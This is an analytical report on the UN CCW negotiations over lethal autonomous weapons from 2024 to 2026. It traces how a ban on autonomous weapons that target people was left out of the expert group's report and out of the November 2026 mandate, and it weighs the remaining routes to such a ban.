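While developers in Ukraine and Russia were adding target-selecting software to drones, diplomats in Geneva were drafting rules for such weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a working group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), discussed successive drafts from 2024 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. None of these texts explicitly banned autonomous weapons that target people. The closest provision, a clause limiting the weapons' targets to certain military objects, was gone by July 2026.

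### What a two-tier treaty would prohibit

Most governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the others. In a joint paper that the United Nations (2025) circulated, 42 states said the GGE's draft follows this approach. But supporters can disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing only systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the prohibition would have restricted armies very little. The ICRC would prohibit much more, but it stressed in a paper for governments that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). In August 2026 Laurent Gisel of the ICRC repeated its call for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable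 and on those that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). A government can therefore support a two-tier treaty without supporting a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The 2023 appeal and the GGE's mandate

In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric made their first joint appeal on autonomous weapons. As Owuamanam recalled in August 2026, they asked states to conclude a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions by 2026.

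The following month the CCW's parties gave the GGE a mandate that stopped short of this. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reminded delegates in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026) that the group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" and leave open what kind of instrument it would be. "Elements" are draft provisions, and an "instrument" could be a treaty or only a political declaration. He said in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that agreeing a binding instrument went beyond the mandate. Even if the GGE succeeded, the parties would have to decide separately whether to negotiate.

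The group had three years, whereas its earlier mandates had lasted one. States hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, which would have left a year to negotiate a treaty. It needed the full three years, so by the time it reported, the 2026 deadline could no longer be met. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 did little to speed up the work. According to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the meeting lasted 31 minutes and dealt mainly with administrative matters, such as the dates of the group's last two sessions.

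The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single country cannot block it. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later, resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York, passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia opposed all three, and the United States opposed the third. These majorities show that most governments want the issue dealt with, but the resolutions are not binding, and none of them bans a weapon.

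In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a March 2026 meeting, Pakistan's delegate describes how the GGE reached consensus on a text in 2023. At one or two in the morning on the final night, delegates were still going through the draft asking each other "Can you live with it?", and they deleted almost everything. Pakistan did not want this to happen again. At the 2026 meeting, Belgium also warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions and reminded delegates that autonomous systems were attacking people as they spoke.

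### The clause that came closest to a ban

In den Bosch introduced his "rolling text" in 2024, calling it his "best guess" at what the set of elements might look like. An early version, which Article 36 (2024) reproduced, described LAWS much as the ICRC describes AWS, as weapons that select and engage a target after activation. After the August session, Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome.

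According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), the November 2024 version restricted LAWS to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A soldier is not an object, so an army that followed this rule could not use an autonomous weapon against people. Article 36 saw the clause as an attempt to address the problem that anti-personnel weapons pose for distinction, but still listed the lack of serious engagement with such weapons as one of the draft's two main shortcomings.

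At the next session, in March 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the clause but asked states to add an explicit prohibition on targeting personnel, mainly because there is no stable, universal profile of a combatant. It added that such weapons would also endanger friendly troops nearby. An explicit ban would also have been stronger because the clause limits only use, which leaves states free to develop and stockpile the weapon. The target profile is mostly software that an army could load in a few hours.

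The clause became weaker in December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) advised states to restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects", without the words "by nature". IHL has no defined category of "military objects", so a state could argue that a bus carrying troops was one. Read literally, the clause still excluded people as targets. But it appeared in a list of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control, so it was not a prohibition.

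The prohibitions in the December text mostly restated existing law. They covered weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They also covered attacks on civilians and any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. None mentioned wounded or surrendering soldiers, even though they are central to the ICRC's legal case against anti-personnel AWS.

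The Chair presented this version in January 2026 to the CCW's observers, who include campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some of them asked for an explicit prohibition on AWS that target people. But the Chair was already urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, so a ban that had not been in the text for the first two years had little chance of being added in the third.

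Support for negotiating a treaty on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly in the meantime, although the text did not contain the ban. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), over 40 states were ready to negotiate on that basis when the March 2026 session began, and over 70 were ready by the time it ended. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128.

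On 7 July the Chair circulated a draft of the final report, and the limit to military objects was no longer in it.

### The ICRC's working paper of 28 August

The ICRC responded three days before the last session with its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It said that the missing ban on weapons that target people and the removal of the limit on targets significantly undermined the text, and it proposed a paragraph to fill each gap.

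One paragraph would prohibit, in all circumstances, developing and using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words come almost unchanged from the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The reference to target profiles extends the same idea to weapons with cameras and trained software. The other paragraph would restore the restriction to military objectives by nature.

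The ICRC still wanted the ban it had recommended in 2021, with no exception for accurate weapons or battlefields without civilians. Its paragraph mentions only development and use, while the 1997 mine treaty also forbids production, stockpiling and transfer. Because the paragraph applies to "LAWS", its reach would depend on how states defined that term.

In the working paper, the ICRC also expects police and other security forces to use anti-personnel AWS if states develop them. It thinks such weapons would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. A CCW protocol would regulate armed conflict, not ordinary policing, so it could not solve these problems directly. A ban on development would leave fewer such weapons for others to buy or steal,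 but it would not stop anyone from adapting a commercial drone.

The ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states to adopt it, preferably with the two additional paragraphs, but did not make its support conditional on either. This was sensible under a consensus rule, because a state hostile to any treaty could have used a dispute about the ban to block the whole report. But it also let a government ignore the ICRC's request and still say truthfully that the ICRC supported the text.

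### The last week of talks

The session opened on 31 August. By 3 September the Chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS. In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further deletions.

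More deletions followed before the report was adopted the next night. The July draft had required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and on 3 September the Chair was still adding explanations of these terms to satisfy delegations that did not recognise them as part of IHL. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the November conference, several states complained that the terms were gone. Austria said "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

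In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, Ireland's delegate lists what the draft report lost from the previous version, the Chair's rolling text of 5 June: predictability, reliability and traceability, the role of ethical perspectives, and legal reviews of systems after modification. The list does not include a ban on targeting people, because the 5 June text did not contain one.

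### What the adopted report prohibits and requires

Delegations at the preparatory meeting disagreed about how much of the prohibitions remained in the report. France said it contained clear prohibitions, and Spain was pleased that it followed the two-tier approach. Cuba complained that the group had eliminated prohibitions. Brazil said the text no longer recognised that existing law forbids weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. The ICRC found that the report recalled general principles of IHL without turning them into specific guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. On these accounts, the report prohibits only part of what IHL already prohibits.

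The report is firmer on the role of humans. It affirms that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law of armed conflict, and lists measures to put them into practice. Italy noted that this control may be direct or indirect. Other provisions cover legal reviews, reducing risks such as bias over the weapon's life cycle, and accountability, which states agreed they cannot transfer to a machine. But Norway pointed out that the report does not require a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

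The wording on control looks like a careful compromise. The July draft referred to "human judgement and control", while the report refers to "control and human judgement", so "human" now modifies only "judgement". The United States had rejected the term "human control" in March, and in September it praised the new paragraphs as a critical advance. Supporters of a treaty can still read the paragraphs as requiring human control, since humans would presumably be the ones exercising it.

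According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and it opposed using them as the basis for a binding instrument. The delegate had a point about the report's status, since the report lists possible provisions and obliges no state to do anything.

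### Paragraph 25: a crewed tank and a lone soldier

Paragraph 25 describes a LAWS, the kind of weapon to which all this applies, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the paragraph's main sentence.

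The reference to death was new in the main sentence. The Chair's earlier wording, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper, covered any combination that could identify, select and engage a target, whatever the result. The December 2025 draft had mentioned loss of life only in a sub-paragraph, to make clear that a system still counted as a LAWS when used only to injure people or damage objects. According to a UN transcript, one delegation opposed a proposal on 31 August to limit the paragraph to weapons that kill, arguing that IHL also protects civilians from injury and that the word "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL.

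Suppose an army releases a drone to search for tanks, and it finds one and kills the three soldiers inside. The drone is a LAWS because it selected a target and the attack caused deaths, but it is not an anti-personnel weapon because its target profile describes a vehicle. If the army releases a second drone to search for people, and it kills a soldier walking alone across a field, that drone is both a LAWS and an anti-personnel AWS. Paragraph 25 does not distinguish between the two drones, although the ban the ICRC wants is based entirely on that distinction.

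The two categories come apart in other cases as well, if one reads the main sentence literally.

| Weapon | LAWS under paragraph 25? | Anti-personnel AWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for tanks and kills a crew | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches for people and kills a lone soldier | Yes | Yes |
| The same drone, if the soldier survives | Yes, because it could have killed | Yes |
| Weapon that fires at people but can only injure them | Probably not | Yes |
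| Weapon that can disable small uncrewed drones but cannot kill anyone | Probably not | No |

The answer for the soldier who survives depends on an explanation the Chair read into the record on 4 September. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole sentence, including the part about loss of life, so what matters is what the weapon can do, not its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but not adopted them. This reading closes a loophole, since a government could otherwise say that its drone was designed to destroy equipment and only happened to kill people. Colombia and Ireland later stressed that the Chair's explanation was important, which suggests that they did not think the paragraph was clear enough without it.

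Prohibiting all LAWS would not achieve the ICRC's ban. It would outlaw drones that target tanks, which the ICRC would allow within limits, and would probably miss weapons built only to injure people, which the ICRC would forbid. The ban needs its own test based on what the target profile represents. The ICRC's proposed paragraph has such a test, but it uses the term "LAWS", so the reference to death in the definition of that term would now apply. The ICRC's 2021 wording would avoid this problem because it covers any force against persons.

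The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in a sub-paragraph of paragraph 25. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets within a category is still a LAWS, but the explanation seems to imply that a weapon sent against a group identified in this way may not be. For example, a crew that spots a particular platoon and releases a munition to attack its members might not be using a LAWS, even though the software selects which soldiers to hit and cannot detect whether one of them is surrendering. The drones near Bakhmut would probably still count, because their maker said they were to attack whatever they found in an area.

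### Sari's criticism of the wording

Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but paragraph 25 only a mixed success, because it leaves important questions open. He mainly criticizes the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated", so a component counted as part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Under that wording, a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it.

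The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in much looser combinations. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a second may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack. These roles may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon.

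The word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, the description could cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari points out that states might have to conduct a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon, and that it is unclear whether they intended this. He does not consider a broad description a flaw in itself.

A ban on anti-personnel AWS would run into the same difficulty. If a network can send any of several weapons against any target its sensors recognise, an inspector cannot tell by examining one drone whether it is anti-personnel or anti-materiel. The target profile may be stored on a remote server, and the same network may hold profiles for both tanks and people. The ban could still prohibit using the network against people, but a prohibition on developing weapons for that purpose would be much harder to apply.

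### Which states wanted the ban

Only the ICRC spoke for the ban at the September preparatory meeting. Its delegate listed the prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons among the outstanding issues that states should resolve in treaty negotiations rather than use as a reason to delay them. None of the 26 states that took the floor mentioned the ban, not even those that listed what they missed in the report. Mexico would have liked stronger provisions on traceability, predictability, testing and bias. Panama regretted the loss of elements that would protect victims of armed conflict, but did not name a rule against targeting people as one of them.

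These states may have stayed silent for reasons other than opposition to a ban. The Chair had spent the year discouraging new proposals, and on 3 September he asked delegations not to recite what they would like to have. States that wanted a treaty had good reason to defend the remaining text. Norway argued that negotiators could settle the outstanding issues later, and several others agreed. But any of these states that considered the ban a priority could easily have mentioned it at the meeting, because the group had already adopted the report and nobody could veto the report any longer.

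The opponents argued against new binding rules in general, so they had no need to address this ban. Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions or prohibitions. It claimed that autonomous weapons have great advantages that can reduce the harm done in war, and said that each state should decide how humans control them. India warned against stigmatising new technology, which is one purpose of a ban. The United States wanted more work on how existing IHL applies, with more meetings each year and expert subgroups.

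Singapore's delegate made the most practical objection. Singapore also hopes for binding rules, but thinks a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use autonomous weapons did not join. The objection is especially strong against a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which would require more of those states than the report they had just accepted. The ICRC can answer that the landmine treaty influenced countries that never joined it, although that influence has weakened.

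## November 2026: the Geneva conference and the routes that remain

The GGE can only suggest provisions. The parties to the CCW decide whether to negotiate a treaty, and they had a chance to do so at their seventh review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The conference instead gave the GGE two more years to "elaborate" an instrument that may not be binding.

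The Swiss weekly newspaper WOZ reported from the conference in *Killerroboter* (2026) that the dispute was about whether, and how quickly, to open official negotiations on a binding treaty. The question of which weapons such a treaty should prohibit, including those that target people, was left for later.

### The appeals before the conference

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, asked states to strengthen the rolling text, to reaffirm in a General Assembly resolution that negotiations are urgent, and to start talks on a new protocol in November. It included weapons that "target humans directly" among those that states should prohibit. It also argued that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and give countries shared standards.

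The paper disputed the promise that new weapons will be more humane, pointing to the widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. That devastation is a reason to distrust such promises, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, because people aimed most of the weapons used in those wars.

On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their 2023 joint appeal and warned that "the risks have intensified". They called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, and noted that scientists and engineers who develop these systems had themselves raised the alarm. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the appeal did not seek a blanket ban and that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle. The ICRC's June paper had called autonomous weapons "already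 a reality", which is true under its broad definition that includes mines and missile defences. The August statement was more cautious about autonomous weapons that target people. It said the world was close to using them, although Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test had been public for more than two months.

On 12 November Spoljaric urged states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines", and the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the conference the next day. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, according to an NPR report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. That was ambitious for a forum that had just spent three years on a list of possible provisions, but not impossible. Supporters of the landmine treaty took about eleven months to get from Axworthy's challenge to an adopted text, though they did not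 face a veto.

### A week of informal talks

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Guterres supported the proposal in a video message and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also urged states to agree on a treaty.

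*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swissinfo report that puts the number of supporters at nearly 100. If all of them were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members. Under the two-thirds rule used in the Oslo landmine negotiations, 86 votes would have carried the proposal even if all 128 parties had voted.

On the first day Russia objected to the agenda and demanded a change to the rules of procedure so that observers such as the European Union could not speak. The conference needed Russia's consent to adopt the agenda or the rules, so from Tuesday delegations negotiated in informal sessions closed to the public. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that the informal sessions were a way around Russia's veto, and that Russia kept the EU and other observers out.

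Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, which in his view deprived it of its mandate to review the Convention. He added that many delegations see the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" because it speaks out strongly about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. Whatever Russia's motive, the closed sessions hurt supporters of a ban, because campaign groups also attend the CCW as observers and find it harder to tell the public which government objected to what when talks are closed.

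The outline of a compromise was circulating by Monday evening. At a reception, Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone. It would open the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. He then approached the American and Russian representatives, WOZ reports. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, worked on the mandate for the rest of the week with Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo.

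The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Western Europe was divided, with Austria, Belgium and Ireland asking for more than France and Germany would support.

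China was not on the diplomats' list. But in a 2022 paper for the GGE, it had proposed prohibiting only a narrow class of weapons, and one requirement for belonging to the class was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. An anti-personnel AWS with an off switch would therefore not be prohibited under that proposal.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

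### What "elaborate" commits states to

The decision directs states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, under international humanitarian law. The GGE will report back in 2028. Its previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group has made modest progress by moving from listing what an instrument might contain to drafting one.

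The decision does not specify that the instrument will be legally binding. Rauf told Deen that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were also removed, at Russia's insistence. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), states will decide the instrument's legal form at the end of the process. After two years of work on a text, they could still declare it a set of guidelines.

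Much of the criticism concerned the replacement of "negotiate" with "elaborate", but the omission of "legally binding" probably matters more. In 2009 the UN General Assembly convened a conference to "elaborate a legally binding instrument" on the arms trade, and it led to a treaty. States that want a treaty can write one under either verb, but the omission lets states that don't want one point out that they never promised a binding instrument.

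For a ban on anti-personnel AWS, the loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. The new mandate does not exclude such a ban, so the ICRC can propose its paragraph again. But a government that wants only guidance on good practice can say that the conference considered a reference to prohibitions and left it out. The GGE's September report, which also lacks the ban, is the obvious starting point for a draft. Even Türkiye, which opposes turning it into a binding instrument, called it "a solid basis" for work under a future mandate, according to a United Nations transcript.

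The instrument will also leave out much of what the public associates with AI in war. To show why the talks are urgent, WOZ cites the first day of the American attack on Iran, when US forces used AI to help select about a thousand targets. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars. Even a strong treaty on AWS would not have covered that software, because it only helped people choose targets.

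### The opponents' reasons

Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient and object to a treaty that would define human control over machines for everyone. Neither country argues that machines should be free of human control.

The United States proposed five years of work on guidelines because it thinks states should first clarify what existing law requires. As the technology changes, governments can revise guidelines faster than they can amend a treaty. Guidelines may also attract states that would never ratify a treaty. Some American allies face adversaries that would be unlikely to accept a ban. South Korea, for example, has a heavily fortified border with North Korea and has not joined the landmine treaty.

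These governments worry that a treaty would restrain only armies that keep their promises. That is even more true of guidelines, which nobody has to follow. But a government can abandon a guideline as soon as an enemy ignores it, while leaving a treaty takes time and does some harm to its reputation. This flexibility is a military advantage for a state that expects to fight a less scrupulous enemy, but it also means that the people the rules should protect may lose that protection when a war starts.

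### Reactions to the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so the campaign will lose one of its most prominent supporters. The Swiss foreign ministry said the result proved that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, but conceded that the main work was still to come.

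The ICRC was less satisfied. In a statement dated 20 November and updated after the agreement, it said the conference had failed to launch negotiations and renewed its call for binding rules. Spoljaric raised the matter on 24 November in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. She demanded human control over every "weapon, technology or method of war", a much broader demand than the proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS.

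Campaigners were even harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". According to ABC News, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objected that states were content to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons enabled atrocities.

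The campaigners are right that no government has accepted a new obligation. But the alternative within the CCW was poor, because Russia could have blocked even this mandate. It is harder to say whether supporters of a treaty should have let the talks collapse. A collapse would have given them an immediate reason to pursue a treaty elsewhere, whereas governments reluctant to break with the major powers can now argue that the CCW should have until 2028.

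### Four routes to a rule

Supporters of a ban can continue in the CCW, seek a mandate from the General Assembly, write a treaty among willing states, or press individual governments for promises.

| Route | Who could stop it | Who would have to comply | Would the main military powers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW until 2028 | Any of the 128 parties | States that join a protocol, or nobody if the result is guidelines | Yes |
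| General Assembly mandate | A majority of voting states | States that join the resulting treaty | Some might attend the talks, but few would join |
| Treaty among willing states | No outside government | States that join | Probably not |
| National or bilateral promises | Each government, for itself | Governments that make the promise, until they withdraw it | Yes, on their own terms |

None of these routes would bind a country that refuses to join. They differ mainly in how much such a country can weaken the rule for the countries that do join.

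### The CCW until 2028

The best argument for the CCW is its membership. Wollenmann told WOZ that it is one of the last multilateral processes in humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council but still takes part in the CCW. If the major powers accepted a protocol there, it would cover most of the world's important armies.

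A protocol needs the consent of only 20 states to enter into force, but first it must be adopted without any party objecting. States agreed to ban blinding lasers because armies could do without them. Some forces are now testing drones that find their own targets, so an equally strict rule on autonomous weapons that target people will be harder to agree on. By 2028, states are more likely to adopt a set of guidelines, or a narrow ban on weapons that no commander would want.

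Supporters of a ban can also use the consensus rule to block an agreement. In 2011 the United States and other military powers backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the treaty other states had already concluded. About 50 governments opposed it, and it failed. The states that want a ban on anti-personnel AWS could reject an instrument that seemed to legitimise these weapons. But they would have to accept leaving without an agreement, which several of them were unwilling to do in November.

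### A General Assembly mandate

The General Assembly could vote to convene negotiations on a treaty covering all AWS or only those that target people. More than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW could take part. Unlike a CCW protocol, such a treaty could also cover police use.

Two earlier treaties are useful precedents. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted the text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from those talks, and none has joined the treaty.

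Support for action on autonomous weapons looks large enough for such a mandate. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on the subject in the Assembly's disarmament committee, up from 156 a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But states can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. Britain and Japan voted for the first one in 2023, yet the EU diplomats counted both among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva.

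The 2025 resolution did not mandate negotiations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots found this extremely disappointing, and explained that the text was meant to complement the GGE's work without prejudging the outcome. Under the new mandate, governments can use the same excuse for another two years. To get negotiations in the Assembly before 2028, supporters would have to persuade cautious states that these can run alongside the GGE.

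### A treaty among willing states

A group of governments could also negotiate without the UN, as some did on landmines. Rauf calls this option an "Oslo Process", after the talks on cluster munitions. Norway started those talks in February 2007, a few months after a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. In his view, whether they do depends on the next two years of talks and their own political will.

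This route offers the best chance of a strict ban, because the participants set the rules and nobody has to accommodate Russia. They could adopt the ICRC's wording, without the GGE's reference to loss of life, and add the prohibitions on production, stockpiling and transfer that the GGE's August paragraph left out. Some countries with a use for the weapons might join. Stop Killer Robots noted that the 42 states that presented a joint paper on the GGE's draft in 2025 included some with a declared military interest in AWS.

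Such a treaty could affect the main producers even if they never joined. Its members would stop buying anti-personnel AWS, which would shrink the export market, and could refuse to supply components and software. If the treaty also prohibited assistance, as the landmine treaty does, American forces might be unable to use such weapons from an ally's territory or in a joint operation. A prohibition can also make a weapon embarrassing to use. India's warning against stigmatising new technology suggests that governments outside a treaty care about this.

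A treaty banning these weapons would probably have less influence than the landmine treaty had. Violations would be much harder to prove, so the governments responsible would be harder to shame. The weapons are made mostly from ordinary drone parts, so a smaller export market would hurt producers less. Large armies can also build the weapons at home. And a state that expects to fight Russia may refuse to join, or may leave later, as five states did with the landmine treaty.

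A treaty that the main producers did not join would probably mainly affect exports, allied operations and countries that have not yet decided whether to buy anti-personnel AWS. It might also discourage the major powers from openly using these weapons in small wars, where their reputation matters more than a slight military advantage. In a war like the one in Ukraine, it probably would not stop either side from using a weapon that worked.

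### National and bilateral promises

The quickest way to reach the main producers is through promises they make themselves. No other state can block such a promise, but the government that makes it also chooses the wording and can usually withdraw it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, lets the Pentagon decide what level of human judgement is appropriate.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the month of the Geneva conference. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, although China said in its account that AI should remain "always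 under human control".

Even a written commitment in these words would not rule out an anti-personnel AWS. A human is "involved" when a crew chooses an area and launches a drone to attack whoever it finds there, and a government could call the weapon controlled because the crew set its limits. A promise would have the effect of a ban only if it stated that a person will choose each human target. The 2024 statement did specify which decision humans would keep.

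Neither government could easily check whether the other kept such a promise. Still, each would give up little by specifically promising not to use anti-personnel AWS first, as long as it doubted that the weapons were reliable. The promise would also weaken the argument that a ban leaves one side at a disadvantage, at least between those two countries.

States can pursue more than one of these routes at the same time. CCW members kept discussing cluster munitions in Geneva while Norway and its partners wrote their own treaty. A group of governments could likewise start drafting a ban on anti-personnel AWS in 2027 and stay in the GGE. The major powers might dislike the competing talks, but the talks would give them a reason to offer more than guidelines in Geneva.

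## 3 December 2026: the call for a specific ban

On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. According to its summary, the world urgently needs a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons systems, and the subtitle refers to the need to "revisit" such a prohibition. Governments had begun signing the landmine treaty in Ottawa on the same date in 1997.

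This does not make the post an appeal by the ICRC itself. Under the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's disclaimer, posts do not amount to ICRC policy "unless specifically indicated", and neither the title nor the summary attributes the call to the ICRC. In-house and external experts review submissions, so the editors presumably thought the idea was worth discussing.

The December title is narrower than that of a post published seven weeks earlier, before the conference. That post, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026), called for rules on autonomous weapons in general.

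### What "revisit" implies

The call revisits a prohibition that others had already proposed. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) lists ten members of the CCW talks that wanted a new protocol to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Seven were Latin American countries, including Panama and Peru, and the others were Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Palestine. The ICRC recommended the ban in the same year, but the GGE's later drafts never included it.

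Panama and Peru, two of those ten, had prominent roles at the November 2026 conference. Panama co-sponsored the proposal to open negotiations, and Peru's ambassador helped write the compromise mandate, which does not mention prohibitions. Both governments may still want the ban, but in November they seem to have cared more about keeping the talks going.

A specific prohibition could be one article of a wider treaty or a separate treaty. The ICRC wants a wider treaty, and in August it said specific prohibitions and restrictions beyond existing law were "indispensable". If governments adopted only the ban on targeting people, the ICRC would get one of the two prohibitions it wants and none of its proposed limits on other autonomous weapons.

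### The August guest post

The blog had already published a plea by Owuamanam for the same prohibition on 12 August. Owuamanam is studying philosophy at Arrupe Jesuit University and has done humanitarian work in conflict-affected parts of Nigeria. He was responding to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May, which called for "disarming" artificial intelligence. Owuamanam thinks states should apply that word literally to weapons.

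Owuamanam's main argument is about conscience. Someone authorises the use of an autonomous weapon, but nobody is aware of a particular death as it happens and chooses it. This is close to Asaro's argument that each killing needs its own human decision. Owuamanam goes further by denying that morally serious people can agree to disagree about it, and he distrusts talk of "acceptable risk" because it can hide what is being decided. His post does not address the concern that a more accurate machine might have spared some civilians.

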